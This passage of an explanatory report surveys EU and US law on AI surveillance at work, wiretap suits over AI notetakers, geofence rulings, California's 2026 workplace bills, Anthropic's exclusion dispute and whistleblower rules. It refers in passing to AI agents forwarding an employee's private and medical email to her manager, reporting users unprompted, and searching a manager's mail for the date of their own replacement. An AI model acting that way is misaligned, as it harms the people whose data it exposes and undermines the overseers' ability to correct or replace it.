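If the firm is in Dublin, it needs a legal ground under the GDPR for everything it does with Ruth's data. Consent is rarely valid between employer and employee, because an employee can't easily refuse. The firm would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, and would have to show that the processing is necessary for those interests and that Ruth's own interests don't outweigh them. Reading her recent mail to list her tasks might pass this test. Forwarding a message about her medical treatment almost certainly wouldn't, because the GDPR permits the use of health data only on a short list of stricter grounds.

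The necessity test gives some legal force to the rule of least privilege. If the agent could do its job with a week of Ruth's inbox, the firm would find it hard to justify access to every mailbox. The firm must also carry out a written impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. If it can't reduce the risk, it must consult the regulator.

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Ruth's manager made the decision to dismiss her, but if he acted on whatever the agent sent him, she could argue that the agent's output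 was itself an automated decision.

In 2020 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million under the GDPR because managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The employees found out when a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for a few hours. The managers had collected the information by talking to people, but an AI agent could compile similar notes from a mailbox in minutes.

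Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The ban would therefore cover software that detects irritation in an employee's voice, but not software that detects it in the wording of her emails.

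The Act's limits on biometric identification mainly concern the police. They may not use real-time face recognition at a distance in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Normally a judge or independent authority must approve each use first. The ban doesn't apply to an employer's cameras in its own office. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that built Bostrom's panopticon could argue that it fell under this exclusion.

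The EU AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate employees or to decide on promotion and dismissal. Employers that use them will have to tell staff beforehand, have trained people oversee the systems and keep logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime. A general assistant that a firm bought to make task lists might not be on the high-risk list until the firm used it to assess people.

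The AI Act has little public record of enforcement so far. National authorities are responsible for most enforcement, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them.

### Platform workers and a missed deadline

EU law protects private conversations more directly for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from processing data about workers' private conversations or their emotional or psychological state, and from collecting personal data while someone is not offering or performing work, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that platforms may not predict whether a worker will join a union.

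Workers also gain a right to human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. If Ruth were a courier and the platform's software read her messages to a recruiter, she would not have to argue about whether reading them was necessary. The surveying firm is probably outside the directive, but Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that the directive may cover many companies outside the gig economy if they offer services through a website or app and use automated monitoring to organise the work.

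Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late November, Human Rights Watch counted only three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. A directive is an instruction to governments, and until a national law exists, a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company.

The Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to the Court of Justice, but this is slow. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing another directive, on whistleblower protection, which had been due by December 2021.

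### Consent and exceptions in US wiretap law

The Wiretap Act would matter much more if the surveying firm's agent listened to Ruth's phone calls as they happened, because listening live clearly can be interception. Violations carry up to five years in prison, fines of up to $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for an organisation, and damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. The federal government seldom prosecutes under the Act. TRAC's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* lists one prosecution and one conviction in fiscal 2026, though this may leave out cases in which wiretapping was not the main charge. Most disputes over AI under the Act are private lawsuits.

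Two exceptions decide many of these suits. Under the U.S. Code (2023), a private person may intercept a communication if one party to it has consented, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). The other exception covers communication service providers acting in the ordinary course of business.

In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied the provider exception to an AI phone service. Megan Lisota had called her dentist several times about appointments. Heartland, which handles office work for the dental chain, used a RingCentral phone system that transcribed and summarised calls and could analyse the caller's tone of voice. Lisota said she had never consented to this.

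Judge Lindsay Jenkins accepted that secret listening was enough of an injury for Lisota to sue. But she dismissed the claim in January 2026, reasoning that RingCentral sells an AI-powered service that can't work without listening to calls. Lisota had also objected that the company used the calls to improve its AI. Jenkins considered this incidental to providing the service, unlike the targeted advertising in earlier cases against Google and Facebook. She dismissed the case again in July, as Busch reports in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. She rejected Lisota's argument that the defendants' reading of the exception would leave it without any limit.

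Lisota's worry is understandable, because on this reasoning a company can make analysis part of its ordinary business by advertising it as a feature. But the exception covers only providers of communication services, so the surveying firm couldn't rely on it just by buying an agent.

### AI meeting recorders in California

California generally requires every party to consent to the recording of a confidential conversation, so one person's agreement to an AI notetaker isn't enough. Seven people sued Otter, whose notetaker joins video meetings and transcribes them. Otter argued that the notetaker was an invited participant and worked as the host's recording tool.

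The National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?* explains that in August 2026 a federal court let much of the case against Otter proceed. A company that only records for its customer can count as an extension of that customer. But the plaintiffs allege that Otter kept the recordings and trained its own models on them, which would make it a third party. The federal wiretap claim also survived, even though the host had consented, because the plaintiffs alleged a wrongful purpose. Otter argued that its purpose was commercial, and the court answered that "committing a tort and seeking a profit are not mutually exclusive". The court decided only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough, and has not found that Otter broke the law.

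The Illinois court treated training on customers' conversations as incidental to the phone service, while the California court treated it as the reason the vendor could count as an eavesdropper. The decisions don't strictly contradict each other because they concern different exceptions, but a company that records meetings now has a strong reason not to train on the recordings.

The Otter case also includes a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires written consent before a company collects voiceprints or face scans. That law has cost companies more than most, partly because individuals can sue under it. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a face recognition case.

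Other suits test what people must know before they can consent. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call would be recorded. She says the notice did not mention SoundHound, the AI company whose voice agent answered. SoundHound allegedly used the conversation to improve its models. In a similar case about an AI phone agent, *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the claims. Granola, another notetaker, takes sound directly from the user's computer and doesn't appear in the meeting. According to the complaint, the company advertises this as a feature.

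People who sue may have trouble showing what an assistant read. In July 2026 a court dismissed a complaint about Google turning on Gemini features in Gmail by default, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The court also would not consider an order against Google, because the plaintiffs could turn the features off themselves. They have since amended the complaint. Ruth can't turn off her employer's agent, so she wouldn't face that second obstacle, but without a record of what the agent opened, she could easily fail to identify any information it had accessed.

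### Location data and the police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, so it doesn't stop a private employer from tracking a phone it issued. Courts long held that people lose this protection for information they hand to a company, such as a bank or a phone network. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a person's location records from a phone company.

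*Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, extended this to much shorter periods. After a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia, police gave Google a geofence warrant, which demands information about all the phones near a place at a particular time. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the police sought only two hours of data. The court held by six votes to three that this was still a search.

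In Okello Chatrie's case, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court majority that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie could not expect privacy because he had opted in to Google's location history. The majority's view could perhaps also apply to people who ask an AI assistant about their health, but the court ruled only on location records.

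The police may still carry out such a search with a valid warrant. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant in this case was reasonable. Whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location data from a broker is a separate question.

Courts mainly enforce the amendment by excluding evidence from criminal trials. This gives police little reason to hold back if they only want to know who attended a meeting and never intend to charge anyone.

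### What California signed

US states have written most of the newer rules on monitoring at work. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, but a notice doesn't limit what an employer may read. On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills that go further.

- AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer a person's emotional state or to collect data from the nervous system. It starts on 1 January 2027.
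- AB 1331 bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms, with limited exceptions, from the same date.
- SB 947, called the No Robo Bosses Act, bans employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss someone. It starts on 1 July 2027.

AB 1883 may cover more than the EU's ban on inferring emotions. The National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* quotes a definition of surveillance tools that includes software that collects information about employees' communications. So it seems that working out Ruth's mood from her emails would be illegal in California, although the Commission's guidelines would allow it under the AI Act. The law refers to an individual's emotional state, so a chief executive like Marc Benioff could probably still ask what employees in general are upset about. The law also has a safety exception, but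 its scope is unclear.

The penalty is at most $500 per violation. If the surveying firm broke the law once for each of its forty employees, it would owe no more than $20,000. Accounts differ on whether employees can sue for themselves. According to the article that quotes the definition, they can't, but another California law lets them claim the penalties on the state's behalf. However, a summary table in the National Law Review's *California Governor Signs Array of Employment Bills, Vetoes Menopause Protected Category Bill* lists a private right to sue.

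The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes the more detailed duties in SB 947. If an employer relies primarily on a system's output to dismiss someone, a person must confirm that output using the underlying information or other evidence. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and that a person checked the output. It can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

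This would help someone like Chris, the employee whom most models in Flynt's simulation wrongly suspected. It would help Ruth less, even if a forwarded email counts as the output of such a system. Her manager would open the email, see that she was talking to a recruiter, and confirm the report. The law also forbids employers from using such systems to infer an employee's protected status, but Ruth had stated her medical problem in the email, so the agent didn't need to infer it.

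Newsom had vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he considered its rules too broad. The vetoed bill would have applied to almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. Under the version he signed, a California employer can still let software remove someone from a promotion list.

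### What a contract can forbid

An AI developer can also restrict monitoring through its contracts. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In March it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep the company's products out of defence contracts.

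Anthropic challenged both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August a federal court in California ruled that the first was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI, and it issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the second designation defines a supply chain risk more broadly, as a risk that "any person" could cause, not only an adversary. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

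Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it declined to answer, and the company had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The Department of War worried that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court's majority thought this reasonable. The dissenting judge would have required proof of malicious intent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had challenged the ruling by 13 November, but the exclusion remained in force.

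A contract binds only the parties that signed it. If a government agency broke a promise to its AI supplier not to monitor citizens, those citizens generally couldn't sue over the contract. The supplier could sue or withdraw its product, but only if it found out, which is difficult when the work is secret. The agency can also buy from a competitor that accepts its terms.

A model that refuses to carry out mass surveillance might enforce the restriction better than a lawsuit could. But the appeals court counted Claude's refusals as evidence of risk. If that reasoning stands, the government will have a stronger case for excluding models that enforce their developers' limits more reliably.

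### When an AI company may or must tell the police

People tell chatbots about crimes they have committed or are considering. Whether the company running the chatbot must report what they say depends on the type of crime. US law requires online providers to report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to the police. The law doesn't require providers to search for this material.

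Federal law mostly permits providers to report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids public communication services from disclosing what their users write. An exception, reproduced by FindLaw, lets a provider give messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress passed the act in 1986 with services such as email in mind, and it is uncertain whether the act covers conversations with an AI system.

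OpenAI announced in August 2025 that when users plan to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company chose this threshold itself. If it searches conversations on its own initiative, the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't apply, because the government isn't doing the searching.

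The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring companies that store material for users to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This requirement covers a chatbot only if it counts as a hosting service.

The surveying firm doesn't offer its mail system to the public, so the US ban on disclosure wouldn't stop it from giving Ruth's messages to the police. The emergency exception is harder to apply when an AI agent on a public service sends a report by itself, because the exception depends on what the provider believed. If no person had read the conversation, it is unclear whose belief would count.

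### Staff who report dangers

Employees of AI companies may learn that a system monitors people illegally or that managers have hidden a failed safety test. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally.

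SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If an engineer discovered that an agent was secretly reading her colleagues' mail, the agent's behavior would probably not meet this definition. She might instead rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities or to a manager. SB 53 is too new to have much of an enforcement record.

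US trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, but this doesn't cover disclosure to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, requires organisations to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

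These rules mostly apply after a company has found out who spoke. A company that searched its messages for a journalist's source, as OpenAI reportedly does, could discover that an employee had written to the attorney general. SB 53 would forbid the company from punishing her for that, but if it fired her, she might have to prove that the letter was the reason.

None of these laws protects an AI agent that reports wrongdoing, and its developer remains free to retrain it.

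### A system that ignores the law

A fine deters a director from illegally monitoring employees to learn who is job-hunting, because he would have to explain the cost, but it can't deter an AI agent that has nothing to lose. Such an agent may still avoid illegal acts if it was trained to, but the size of the penalty has no direct effect on whether it does.

The law therefore has to prevent unprompted reporting before it happens. A firm that could be liable for what its agent sends has a reason to stop the agent from writing to outsiders, but that reason is weak if the penalty is small. A firm that would pay at most $500 for a violation may decide that giving the agent broad permissions is worth it.

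The law would be harder to apply to an agent that searched Tom's mail for the date of its own replacement. The agent might need only the access the firm had given it, so Tom would have no break-in to discover. If he did find out, his remedy would be to shut it down, which he could do without a court's permission.

Enforcement can fail even against an ordinary company if the company is outside the regulator's jurisdiction. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the internet. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece had already fined it €20 million each. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable.

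The difficulty would be even greater under a machine authority, because courts rely on officials to carry out their judgments. If those officials in practice obeyed the machine, a judgment against it would take effect only if the machine accepted it.
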